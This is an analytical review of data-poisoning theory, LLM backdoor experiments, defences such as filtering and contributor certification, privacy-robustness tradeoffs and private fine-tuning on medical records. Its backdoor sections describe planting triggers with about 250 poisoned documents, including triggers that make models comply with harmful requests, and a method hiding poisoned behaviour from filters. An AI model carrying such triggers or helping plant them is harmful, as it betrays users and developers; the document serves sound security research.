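Many attackers want to change only some of a model's decisions. A loan applicant, for example, might tamper with a bank's training data so that the bank's model approves their application. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of attack for yes-or-no questions. The attacker sees the n training examples and the input they want the model to get wrong, and may replace a fraction η of the examples. The learner doesn't know which input is the target.

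The result depends on the VC dimension of the set of models that the learner chooses from. This is the largest number of inputs that those models can label in every possible combination. A set with VC dimension 3, for example, contains a model for each of the eight ways to answer yes or no to some three inputs. Let d now stand for this number instead of the number of parameters. If some model in the set is perfect on honest data, there is a distribution of inputs on which every learner's error under attack is at least

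min{ηd/32, 1/100}.

The distribution in the proof has one very common input and d − 1 rare ones, each with a probability of η/2 and a random correct answer. A rare input appears about ηn/2 times in the training data. At least half the time it appears no more than ηn times, which is few enough for the attacker to relabel every copy. The learner then has no reliable evidence of the correct answer, because the other inputs contain no information about it. These rare inputs resemble the singletons in Feldman's long-tail argument. A model has to rely on the few examples it has of a rare input, so an attacker who controls those examples can determine the model's answer.

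Hanneke and colleagues also proved that a suitable learner can keep the error below 42ηd. It splits the data into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. An attacker who changes ηn examples can affect only about a seventh of the models, which is too few to overturn a clear majority.

The two bounds are far apart. With a million examples, 100 of them poisoned, and a VC dimension of 10, the lower bound is 0.003% and the upper bound is 4.2%. But both grow in proportion to ηd, as Hanneke and colleagues set out to show.

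The assumption of a perfect model doesn't suit language, where the same words can have several reasonable continuations. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that an attacker can push the error above that of the best model in the set by about √(ηd), up to logarithmic factors. When ηd is small, √(ηd) is much larger than ηd. If ηd is 0.01%, √(ηd) is 1%.

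The learner must also make some of its choices at random. For example, suppose a learner predicts the next toss of a nearly fair coin from past tosses. If it follows a fixed rule, it has to switch from "tails" to "heads" at some exact count, and an attacker who knows the next toss can push the count just past that point. Hanneke and colleagues showed that this can drive a fixed rule's error close to 100%, even with few changes. If the learner instead shifts its odds of guessing "heads" gradually as the count changes, the attacker gains much less from altering the count.

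### Does a handful of examples suffice?

If the error grows with ηd, an attacker needs only about n/d poisoned examples. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued from this bound in 2022 that "a handful of, perhaps even a single" poisoned example is enough in models with many more parameters than examples. They later dropped the bound from their revision.

This doesn't follow. They acknowledge in a footnote that d in the theorem is the VC dimension, but then reason as if it were the number of parameters. Larger networks do tend to have a larger VC dimension, so the substitution is more rough than absurd. A more serious problem is that the lower bound never exceeds 1%, however large d becomes, so the theorem doesn't show that a model is "completely vulnerable". The 1% is also for a worst-case distribution.

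A single poisoned example also adds little in these formulas. With no attacker, the best guarantee for n examples and VC dimension d is an error of about d/n if a perfect model exists, and an excess error of about √(d/n) if not. Putting η = 1/n into the poisoning bounds gives the same expressions. When d is larger than n, neither formula gives any guarantee, even if all the data are clean. Yet very large networks learn from clean data, so the VC dimension is a poor guide to how they behave, with or without attackers.

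Current language models have fewer parameters than training examples if each predicted token counts as an example, as it does for El-Mhamdi and colleagues. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter.

The paper also makes an informal argument that holds up better than the theorem. In linear or logistic regression, each example affects the model in only one direction. If there are more directions than examples, some are unaffected by honest data, and an attacker can set those freely. In a spam filter with one weight for every word, for example, if a word never occurs in honest mail, a single poisoned message determines its weight, however many honest messages the developer has. The attack therefore works even when the model is smaller than its dataset, as long as there is a direction that no honest example affects.

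### Backdoors in language models

Backdoors exploit such directions, since the attacker can pick a trigger that hardly anyone writes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. Earlier work had assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the paper's experiments.

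Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained 36 of the models on the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got either half or double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers used these documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

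The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Success was measured by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the successful attacks caused increases of more than 200. The backdoors appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. The largest models had by then seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference.

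The team then taught a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which varied between 0.1% and 5%. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned ones required. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as one without a backdoor.

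The behaviours in these experiments, producing gibberish and changing language, are simple, and a more complicated one, such as sabotaging a task in certain circumstances, might take more poisoned examples. The largest dataset was also only a fiftieth the size of VaultGemma's. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and they describe the earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In their own tests, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, for reasons they could not explain.

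### Why the averaging theorem doesn't explain this

El-Mhamdi and colleagues could cite this experiment to support their conclusion, but it doesn't support their theorem. The table compares the smallest and largest models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and uses the poisoned share of tokens as the share of malicious users. The error limit uses their assumption that Δ² equals the number of parameters.

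| With 250 poisoned documents | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Squared error that no method can rule out | 0.37 | 0.017 |
| Furthest the attackers can move a plain average | 0.007% of Δ | 0.0003% of Δ |
| Does the backdoor work? | yes | yes |

The backdoor works just as well in the larger model, which should be safer by the theorem's measure because the attackers' possible effect on the average is smaller by a factor of more than 20. Both squared errors are below 1, far less than the million that El-Mhamdi and colleagues present as alarming.

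This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an attack can do more damage than the lower bound. But the third row of the table gives an upper limit, which shows that even a plain average stays within a few millionths of Δ of the honest one in the larger model, and that model still has a backdoor. An accurate average is therefore not enough for security. The distance between two averages doesn't depend on the direction in which they differ, but a small push repeated over many steps is enough to create a backdoor if it is in a direction that honest text doesn't push against.

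The bound for targeted attacks doesn't explain the result either. If the number of parameters stands in for the VC dimension, ηd is about 21,000 for 250 documents and 8,400 for 100. Both values are far past the point where the bound reaches its 1% ceiling, so the bound is the same for the attack that worked and the one that failed. In the fine-tuning experiments, adding clean data to the same model's training set reduced ηd by a factor of up to about 100 but hardly weakened the attack.

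The theorems limit every possible method, while Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training without a defence. For a fixed set of models, Hanneke and colleagues report that a suitable learner's error falls to zero as the dataset grows, provided the attacker's share of the data also shrinks towards zero. A constant number of poisoned documents meets this condition, so 250 documents may be enough to defeat today's usual methods but not every method.

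To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the learner that votes would split its data into about 1,750 parts and train a model on each. If the data contained 260 billion tokens, each model would get only about 150 million, enough for about 7 million parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In return, the developer would get a certificate of how many changed documents each answer could withstand. If 1,200 models voted yes and 550 voted no, for instance, no change to 324 or fewer documents could reverse the result, though the result could still be wrong. The claim that security reduces accuracy fits this method better than it fits the averaging theorem, although nobody has proved that every defence must lose this much accuracy.

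### Filtering

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training. Souly and colleagues point out that the developer has the advantage of moving second, since the attacker must publish the documents before the developer inspects them. A filter can also discard some clean documents by mistake without losing much data. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, a dataset of 260 billion tokens would hold about 155 million of them, and a filter that wrongly discarded 155,000 would remove only 0.1% of the text. The loss would matter more if the discarded documents were mostly unusual ones, which may be a model's only source on a rare subject.

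A filter that catches most of the poison can still fail. If an attacker places 10,000 poisoned documents and 250 are sufficient, the filter has to remove more than 97.5% of them. Gibberish is probably easy to detect, but fluent text with a false message is much harder. *Winter Soldier* (2025), which El-Mhamdi co-authored, describes a method that makes a model learn a chosen response to a prompt although neither appears in the training data, so a filter that searches for suspicious prompt-response pairs would find nothing. After training, developers can also try to provoke hidden behaviour, and they can continue training on clean data.

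### Known sources and certified contributors

Developers could also train only on text from sources they trust. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that there is too little of it. They count even most books as unverified, because many contain prejudice, propaganda or outdated medical advice. But they estimate that the world's books hold 10 trillion words, close to the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's dataset. The shortage is therefore more of checked, digitized and legally usable text than of text overall.

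Reputable sources can also be poisoned. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

Knowing where text comes from still helps, because a developer can limit how much any one source contributes. With a cap of ten documents per source, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to control 25 sources. The cap achieves little if the attacker can easily create new sources, such as fake accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore recommend certifying the people who provide data. The ideal would be "proof of personhood", a unique digital identifier limited to one per person. Several existing schemes approximate this by having people vouch for one another. Certificates could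 also record a contributor's expertise.

Certifying contributors would work better against propaganda than against backdoors. The effect of propaganda that tries to shift what a model says on widely discussed subjects depends on the attackers' share of all users. If certification removed 99% of fake accounts, the squared error in the averaging theorem would fall by a factor of about 10,000. A backdoor depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, and a government or a criminal group could probably recruit 25 real people to contribute them. Certification also doesn't protect against the company that trains the model.

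El-Mhamdi and colleagues fear that generative AI will make fake accounts as numerous as real ones. In that case f = N/2, and by the averaging theorem the unavoidable error is Δ itself, and no method can guarantee anything better than ignoring the data. Learning anything from users would then require identifying real people.

### Harmful text from honest users

Even perfect certification would not solve a problem raised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, that honest people write harmful text too. Disinformation campaigns exploit this by getting real people to like and share their messages, so an attacker's text reaches the training data through honest users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that an accurate average would also reproduce people's neglect of "mute news", their term for important matters that receive too little attention. They mention early 2020, when few people were discussing COVID-19,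 and research finding that Chinese government propaganda mostly tries to distract the public from controversial subjects instead of arguing about them.

This is a good objection to treating the honest average as the goal, but it is not another impossibility result. The theorem assumes that the developer wants the honest average and limits how closely anyone can estimate it. Developers who want something else need other information, such as people's judgments about which texts a model should imitate. Tournesol, a non-profit project with which one of the authors is affiliated, collects similar judgments about online content. Attackers can submit false judgments too, so such a project needs its own protection against poisoning.

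## Requiring privacy and robustness together

A developer who wants a model to be both private and robust has to accept both averaging bounds. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) showed that each requirement also makes the other harder to meet when users don't trust the server that collects their contributions. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the 2023 revision of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper.

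### The joint bound

In the theorem, each user adds noise to their own contribution before sending it. When each user sends a single contribution, this is called local differential privacy.

Suppose N users each send a vector of d numbers with a length of about 1, and a fraction η of the users are malicious. The squared error of any averaging method is then at least of the order of

η/ε² + d/(ε²N) + ηG²,

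leaving out constants and logarithms. G² is the average squared distance between an honest user's vector and the honest average, so it measures heterogeneity. The formula in this form comes from a position paper by Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, whose current version dates from 2025.

The privacy term, d/(ε²N), is the error due to requiring local privacy alone. Each user must add noise of about 1/ε to every coordinate, and averaging over N users divides the noise's squared size by N. The disagreement term, ηG², is the error due to requiring robustness alone, and it grows with the differences between honest users.

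The cross term, η/ε², appears only when the method must be both private and robust. It arises because the noise that hides honest users' data from the server also hides attacks. Suppose each honest user sends a number between −1 and 1, and 1% of users are malicious. Without noise, the server can reject anything outside that range, so the attackers can move the average by at most 0.02. With ε = 0.1, honest users add noise of about 10, so a message of 10 looks ordinary. If all the attackers send 10, they move the average by about 0.1.

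To prove the cross term, Allouah and colleagues consider one user whose data could be anything, f users whose data are all −1, and N − f − 1 users whose data are all +1. The server doesn't know which N − f users are honest, so its answer has to be accurate for every possible group of that size. The answer therefore has to depend on the first user's data, and more strongly when f is larger. But that user's messages are private, which limits how accurately anyone can learn the data from them.

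The squared shift in the numerical example is 0.01, which is η²/ε², while the cross term η/ε² is 1. The difference seems to come from the proof's worst case, which includes contributions of length about 1/(4√η), or 2.5 when η is 1%. Longer contributions need more noise to hide them. With noise of 25, the attackers could move the average by 0.25, a squared shift of η/(16ε²). A developer who limits every contribution to length 1 may therefore do better than the cross term suggests.

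The published proof also has restrictive conditions. In the original theorem, each user holds m records, and the privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, the theorem requires ε to be at most about 0.006. When each user has one record, it requires Nδ to be at least 1/2 and at most 1/8, which is impossible. The proof therefore doesn't cover local differential privacy, the case for which the position paper states the formula. Allouah and colleagues note that an older technique would remove the conditions but give a slightly weaker bound. Other researchers had already established the privacy term for local differential privacy, so the cross term is the main part in doubt.

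### Which term is largest

The table uses the formula as written, with ε = 1, 1% malicious users and G² = 0.25. A developer who ignored the data and always answered zero would get a squared error of about 1. The last column gives the privacy term when a trusted server adds the noise.

| Model and users | Privacy term | Cross term | Disagreement term | Privacy term with a trusted server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
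| 100 parameters, 1 million users | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 million parameters, 10 million users | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 billion users | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 10⁻⁶ |

The cross term is larger than the privacy term only if there are more attackers than parameters. The small model in the first row has 100 parameters and faces 10,000 attackers, so its cross term is the largest. For the cross term to exceed the privacy term in a model with a trillion parameters, there would have to be over a trillion attackers, far more than there are people. For a foundation model, local privacy alone makes the average useless, and the attackers add almost nothing to the error.

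If each participant holds m records and the guarantee covers only one record, the privacy term and the cross term are both divided by m². With 100 hospitals holding 10,000 records each, a million parameters and ε = 1, the privacy term is 0.0001 and the cross term is negligible. Disagreement between hospitals would then be the main source of error. But the guarantee would be weak for a patient with many records, and it wouldn't hide facts about the hospital as a whole.

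### When a trusted party adds the noise

A company that trains on its own servers already has the raw text. It can look for malicious contributions and discard them, average the rest, and add noise once at the end. The noise protects people from anyone who later uses the model, but not from the company. Google had access to the raw text when it trained VaultGemma, so the joint bound doesn't apply to that model.

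If the company adds noise after filtering, attackers can't use that noise to hide their contributions from the filter. But the filter can leak information, because one person's data may affect which other contributions it rejects, so the noise has to conceal this effect too. Research on statistical estimation shows that this need not reduce accuracy much, and that robustness can even help protect privacy.

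Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, gave a general recipe for turning a robust method into a private one. Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou independently found the same recipe in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023). It works as follows:

1. For each possible answer, count how many people's data someone would have to change before the robust method returned roughly that answer.
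2. Choose an answer at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε × count).

Changing one person's data changes each count by at most one, which makes the result private with a budget of 2ε. The result is also accurate, because a robust method gives a badly wrong answer only after many people's data have changed. For example, suppose the median age in a group is 40, and raising it to 45 would require changing 40 people's ages. With ε = 0.5, the recipe is about 500 million (e²⁰) times less likely to return 45 than 40.

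For bell-shaped data with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d coordinates, estimating the population mean to within a distance α takes roughly

d/α² + d/(αε) + (d log R)/ε

people, where R is a known limit on the length of the mean. With d = 1,000, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 100,000, 10,000 and about 6,900. The 100,000 people are necessary even without privacy, so privacy increases the total by only about 17%. The method also tolerates a small share of malicious data, at the cost of an extra error roughly proportional to that share.

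Conversely, Hopkins and colleagues cite a proof that a private method is automatically robust if it almost never fails. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, changing k people's data can raise the probability of failure by a factor of at most e^(kε). If a method with ε = 1 fails on clean data with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, it fails with probability at most e⁻⁵⁰ after an attacker changes 50 people's data.

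These results don't contradict the joint bound, mainly because they assume someone trustworthy sees the raw data. They also assume honest data are independent samples from a known kind of distribution, such as a bell curve, while the joint bound allows honest users to differ in any way that keeps their heterogeneity below G².

Even with a trusted party, a robust method isn't private by itself. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. First, privacy has to hold on every dataset, while robustness makes sense only under assumptions about the honest data. Second, a robust method only has to withstand outliers, while a private one must also be insensitive to changes in ordinary data points. The paper shows how to overcome both problems for methods with suitable extra properties.

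The recipe's basic form is too slow for practical use because it has to score every possible answer. Hopkins and colleagues give efficient versions for some problems, including estimating the mean of normally distributed data, but not for training a neural network.

Privacy alone gives a language model little provable protection against poisoning. VaultGemma's guarantee limits the effect of a single poisoned sequence. But with 250 poisoned documents, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the simple rule for groups allows the probability of bad behaviour to rise by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰ or more, so the guarantee offers no protection. By the rough estimate used earlier for rare facts, 250 sequences that all push in the same direction with full force would outweigh VaultGemma's noise about five to one, though the noise might still weaken such an attack in practice.

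### Two methods for an untrusted server

When users don't trust the server, the server has to find attackers among very noisy messages. Noise of 1/ε in each of d coordinates has a total length of about √d/ε, but its size in any single direction is only about 1/ε. Older robust methods, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, don't make full use of this, because their guaranteed squared error depends on the spread of the messages summed over all directions, which can be d times the spread in the worst direction.

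Allouah and colleagues therefore designed SMEA (Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging), whose error depends only on the worst direction. For every possible group of N − f users, it measures how much their vectors vary in the direction where they vary most. It then returns the average of the vectors in the group with the smallest value. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, training with SMEA matches the joint bound up to a logarithmic factor.

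The number of groups makes SMEA impractical. With 7 users, including 3 attackers, there are 35 groups, but with 100 users, including 10 attackers, there are about 17 trillion. Computing the variation within each group takes time proportional to d³ in the worst case. Allouah and colleagues tested SMEA on a 69-parameter model that detects phishing websites, with 7 users, including 3 attackers. Its accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19, though somewhat lower under one of the four attacks.

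In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) replaced SMEA with a much faster method, CAF (Covariance bound-Agnostic Filter). CAF starts by giving every vector a weight of 1. It then repeatedly finds the direction in which the weighted vectors vary most and reduces the weights of those farthest from the average in that direction. It stops when the total weight falls below N − 2f, which takes at most 2f rounds, and returns the weighted average from the round in which this maximum variation was smallest.

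The basic version of CAF takes time on the order of f(Nd² + d³). The experiments used a version that approximates the worst direction and takes time on the order of fNd log d. With 30 users, 3 attackers and 10 million parameters, CAF took 100 times as long as a plain average, while SMEA took over 117,000 times as long.

The 2025 paper also reduces the noise by relaxing the threat model slightly. Each pair of users agrees on a secret that the server doesn't know and uses it to generate the same random vector. One of them adds the vector to their message and the other subtracts it, so the two cancel in the sum. The server can remove this noise from a single message only if it knows the secrets, and malicious users can reveal only the secrets they hold. Each user also adds a small amount of independent noise.

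The main privacy term is then about (f + 1)d/(ε²N²). With 10 million parameters, 10 million users and 1% attackers, this is 0.01, compared with 1 under local privacy and 10⁻⁷ with a trusted server. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, the term is 10, which is still worse than ignoring the data. Each user also needs a shared secret with every other user. That is easy for 100 hospitals, but 10 million phones would need about 50 trillion secrets.

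Allouah and colleagues tested the method on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 100 participants. With 5 attackers and no collusion with the server, the method reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training under local privacy reached roughly 30% at most.

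These are good results against the attacks, but the privacy budgets (ε) were very large, between 26 and 40. Even ε = 26.4 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 300 billion. A second set of tests used 11 to 15 participants and a trusted server, with ε = 13.7 for each training example. The experiments show that CAF can filter very noisy contributions, but they don't show that it works under strict privacy or for large models.

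### Efficiency as a third constraint

Allouah and colleagues argue in their position paper that no machine-learning system can be robust, private towards its users and efficient all at once under the usual worst-case threat models.

A theorem supports the claim about privacy and robustness, but the claim about computing time rests on the speed of known algorithms, so a faster algorithm could overturn it. CAF already weakens that claim. The position paper calls CAF's d³ running time a bottleneck but omits the faster version that the same three authors had used in their experiments. For 10 million parameters, d³ is 10²¹, while the faster version's d log d is about 2 × 10⁸.

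The paper does cite a lower bound that involves communication. If each user sends at most b bits, the squared error under local privacy is at least of the order of

d/(N · min(ε², b)).

When ε is 1 or less, one bit per user is enough to make the minimum equal to ε². Limited communication can therefore affect this bound only when privacy is looser.

Encrypted systems provide better evidence that combining privacy and robustness takes a lot of computation. One system computes a robust average of encrypted updates, so the server never sees an individual update. For 9 participants and 713,000 parameters, a single average takes over two minutes, about 110 times as long as in an encrypted system without robustness.

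Allouah and colleagues conclude that developers should relax the worst-case assumptions openly. They recommend stating what attackers can do, how much attackers cooperate, whom the users trust, which failures are acceptable and how the developer tested the system. A developer should also report privacy, robustness and resource use together. For example, a developer might report ε = 10, an accuracy loss of at most 10% when 1% of participants are malicious, and 40 kilobytes of communication per user in each round.

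This is sensible advice whether or not efficiency is a fundamental constraint. The privacy term depends heavily on whether users trust the server, so a developer who advertises "differential privacy" without naming the trusted party omits the most important assumption.

### The position paper's experimental evidence

The position paper also has a table of three experiments meant to demonstrate the three-way conflict. The table's figures don't match those in the original studies well.

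Its keyboard example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018). They simulated federated learning with Reddit posts and trained a 10-million-parameter model to predict the next word. The attacker trained a copy of the model with a backdoor, then multiplied its update by 100 so that the backdoor would survive averaging with the other participants' updates.

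The language-model example comes from Wan, Wallace and colleagues' *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They added 20 to 400 poisoned examples to data for teaching models to follow instructions, so that the models would treat any text mentioning a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million.

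| Experiment | Figures in the position paper | Figures in the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 20,000 participants, backdoor works 94% of the time | 83,293 participants, almost 100% immediately after a single attack |
| Instruction tuning | LLaMA-7B, 92% failure | T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, nearly 100% of negative texts misclassified |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% malicious, 80% "attack accuracy" | No such attack rate; close to 80% is the defended model's accuracy in a test with 13 to 15 participants |

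The Fashion-MNIST entry is the most serious error because it appears to present a successful defence as a successful attack. The position paper also says that a single poisoned instruction was enough in Wan and colleagues' study, but they describe attacks with as few as 100 examples.

The corrected figures still show that poisoning works, but they are weak evidence of a conflict with privacy. Wan and colleagues tested defences that filtered the data or limited the model's capacity, neither of which is a privacy method. Differential privacy requires a limit on the length of each update, so it would also weaken the simplest version of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack, which relies on sending an unusually long one.

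### Robustness to manipulated inputs

A developer may also want the finished model to withstand manipulated inputs. The averaging theorems don't cover this aim, but two older results suggest that it can also conflict with privacy.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) studies smooth models, whose output changes only slowly as the input changes, so they resist small manipulations. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each with k input numbers and a partly random label. If it fits the labels more closely than the true pattern does, then under fairly general conditions its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about √(nk/p). Fitting the examples smoothly therefore takes about nk parameters, although about n are enough to fit them without smoothness.

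The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so the parameter count rises from about 60,000 to about 47 million. With the same batch size and privacy budget, private training of a model with 784 times as many parameters adds a noise vector 28 times as long.

Privacy and robustness are in tension, but the two results don't together prove that a model can't be both private and smooth. A model that fits labels more closely than the true pattern does has to memorize some of their random errors, and strict differential privacy prevents much of this memorization. A private model can therefore be smooth with fewer parameters, though it may be less accurate. The theorem also applies poorly to language models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has far fewer parameters than training tokens, and an attacker who gets a chatbot to ignore its instructions usually writes new text instead of making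 a tiny numerical change to the input.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) reported experimental evidence that robustness and privacy conflict in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They studied image classifiers trained to resist manipulated pictures. An attacker tried to guess whether a given picture had been in the training set. The attacker's advantage over random guessing was up to 4.5 times as large as for ordinary classifiers. At that ratio, an attacker who is right 55% of the time against an ordinary classifier would be right 72.5% of the time against a robust one.

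A likely reason is that these defences make the model give the right answer for every slightly altered version of a training picture. Each picture then influences the model more, and the model's behaviour differs more between training pictures and new ones.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its small classifiers were trained on the same pictures many times, whereas a large language model is trained on most of its pretraining text only a few times. Developers usually train language models to resist manipulated prompts later, on a separate set of attack examples. If the same effect occurs during that later training, it would most directly expose those examples, which need not contain personal data.

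The leak also occurred in models trained without differential privacy. DP-SGD gives the same formal guarantee on manipulated examples if each manipulated copy depends only on the original example and the current model, and the developer clips the combined gradient of all copies of an example. Training on manipulated examples would then lower accuracy instead of increasing leakage.

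## What adapting a foundation model protects and what it inherits

Most organisations that use a foundation model did not train it. A hospital, for example, might download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its patients' notes to help doctors summarise records. The developer and the hospital have then each trained the model on different data, and a privacy guarantee from one doesn't cover the other's data.

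The table follows such a model from pretraining to a patient's request for deletion. It assumes that the hospital fine-tunes with DP-SGD.

| Step | Whose data are at risk | Effect of the hospital's differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| A company pretrains the model | People who appear in web text | None |
| The hospital fine-tunes it | Past patients | None against the hospital, or against a cloud company that runs the training, because both have the raw notes |
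| Doctors use the model, or the hospital shares it | Past patients | Limits what anyone can learn about one note from the model's answers or parameters |
| A doctor types in a new patient's details | The new patient | None |
| A past patient asks for deletion | That patient | Limits how much the model retained, but doesn't delete the notes |

The first row follows from the definition of differential privacy, which here compares fine-tuning with and without one note. The downloaded model is the same in both cases. A method that ignored the notes and returned that model unchanged would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, even if the model could output someone's home address from its pretraining data. The people in that data have a guarantee only if the base model comes with its own, as VaultGemma does.

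### What hospital models leak without privacy

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to suggest diagnoses. Fine-tuning made the diagnoses more accurate, but the models reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information (the US legal term for health data that can identify a patient). The team read 200 outputs by hand and found 98 cases of other potentially sensitive details, such as family relationships and treatments.

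That test assumed an attacker who already has the beginning of a patient's note. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) asked what people with less information could learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US medical practices. Someone who knew only public facts, such as a patient's name, age and occupation, recovered very little text from the notes and guessed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

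Someone who knew the details in a patient's appointment reminder did much better, and 95.9% of the notes the model generated from those details contained passages from the patient's real records. The outputs also revealed diagnoses. Given a random pair of patients, only one of whom had an abortion on record, someone could use the outputs to identify that patient about 91% of the time. For HIV the figure was 82%. The team also tested similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, to separate memorization from guesses based on age and sex.

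About 36% of the matching text was template language, such as section headings, which reveals nothing about a patient. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis to get an upper bound on the harm.

Medical notes are a difficult case because doctors often copy text from one note into the next. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) lists repetition among the strongest influences on whether a model reproduces its training data. A hospital could remove copied passages before training, which should reduce leakage but gives no guarantee. It could also leave the model's parameters unchanged and train only a prompt. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training only a prompt performs competitively and makes it harder to tell which examples a developer used.

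### How well private fine-tuning works

Until about 2021, training language models with DP-SGD usually produced either poor models or meaningless privacy guarantees. Many researchers blamed the noise, whose length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that private fine-tuning can work well with models of hundreds of millions of parameters and fewer than 400,000 examples. The table gives some of its results.

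| Task and measure | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing restaurants from a table of facts (BLEU, higher is better) | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| Casual conversation (perplexity, lower is better) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| Casual conversation (people's ratings, higher is better) | 2.82 | 3.09 | 3.26 |

BLEU measures how closely a text matches reference texts written by people. In the conversation task, human-written replies got a rating of 3.74. A privately fine-tuned model classified 93% of film reviews correctly at ε = 3.

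Much of the improvement came from changing the training settings. Developers usually fine-tune with small batches and small steps, which works poorly with DP-SGD because a small batch leaves more noise in the average. Li, Tramèr and colleagues used large batches and large steps. They also made each task resemble pretraining. To classify film reviews, they had the model fill in the blank in "It is ___" and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible", rather than adding a new component. For one model at ε = 3, this second change raised accuracy from 86% to 92%.

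Larger models did better, even though they received more noise. On the conversation task at ε = 8, the smallest GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.6, and a larger version had 19.3. Methods that update only a few parameters were not consistently better than updating all of them. These results fit the explanation that fine-tuning gradients vary mainly in a few directions, so most of the noise does little harm.

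Pretraining was essential, however. GPT-2 trained from random parameters on the restaurant task at ε = 8 scored 24.2 BLEU, compared with 63.2 with pretraining.

Later studies suggest that private fine-tuning also works for medical text, though less well than ordinary fine-tuning. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports a perplexity of 37.3 on medical conversations before fine-tuning, 20.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 24.3 to 25.3 after private fine-tuning. The private models kept about 70–75% of the improvement. They also tended to favour the most common answer, which is worrying in a medical model because rare conditions matter.

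Researchers have found ways to reduce the performance lost to private training. *DP-SelFT* (2026) improves results by choosing which parts of the model receive noisy updates. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of training a model of fixed size to assign diagnosis codes. The most effective was to train a "teacher" model privately and then train a smaller "student" on synthetic notes and labels from the teacher.

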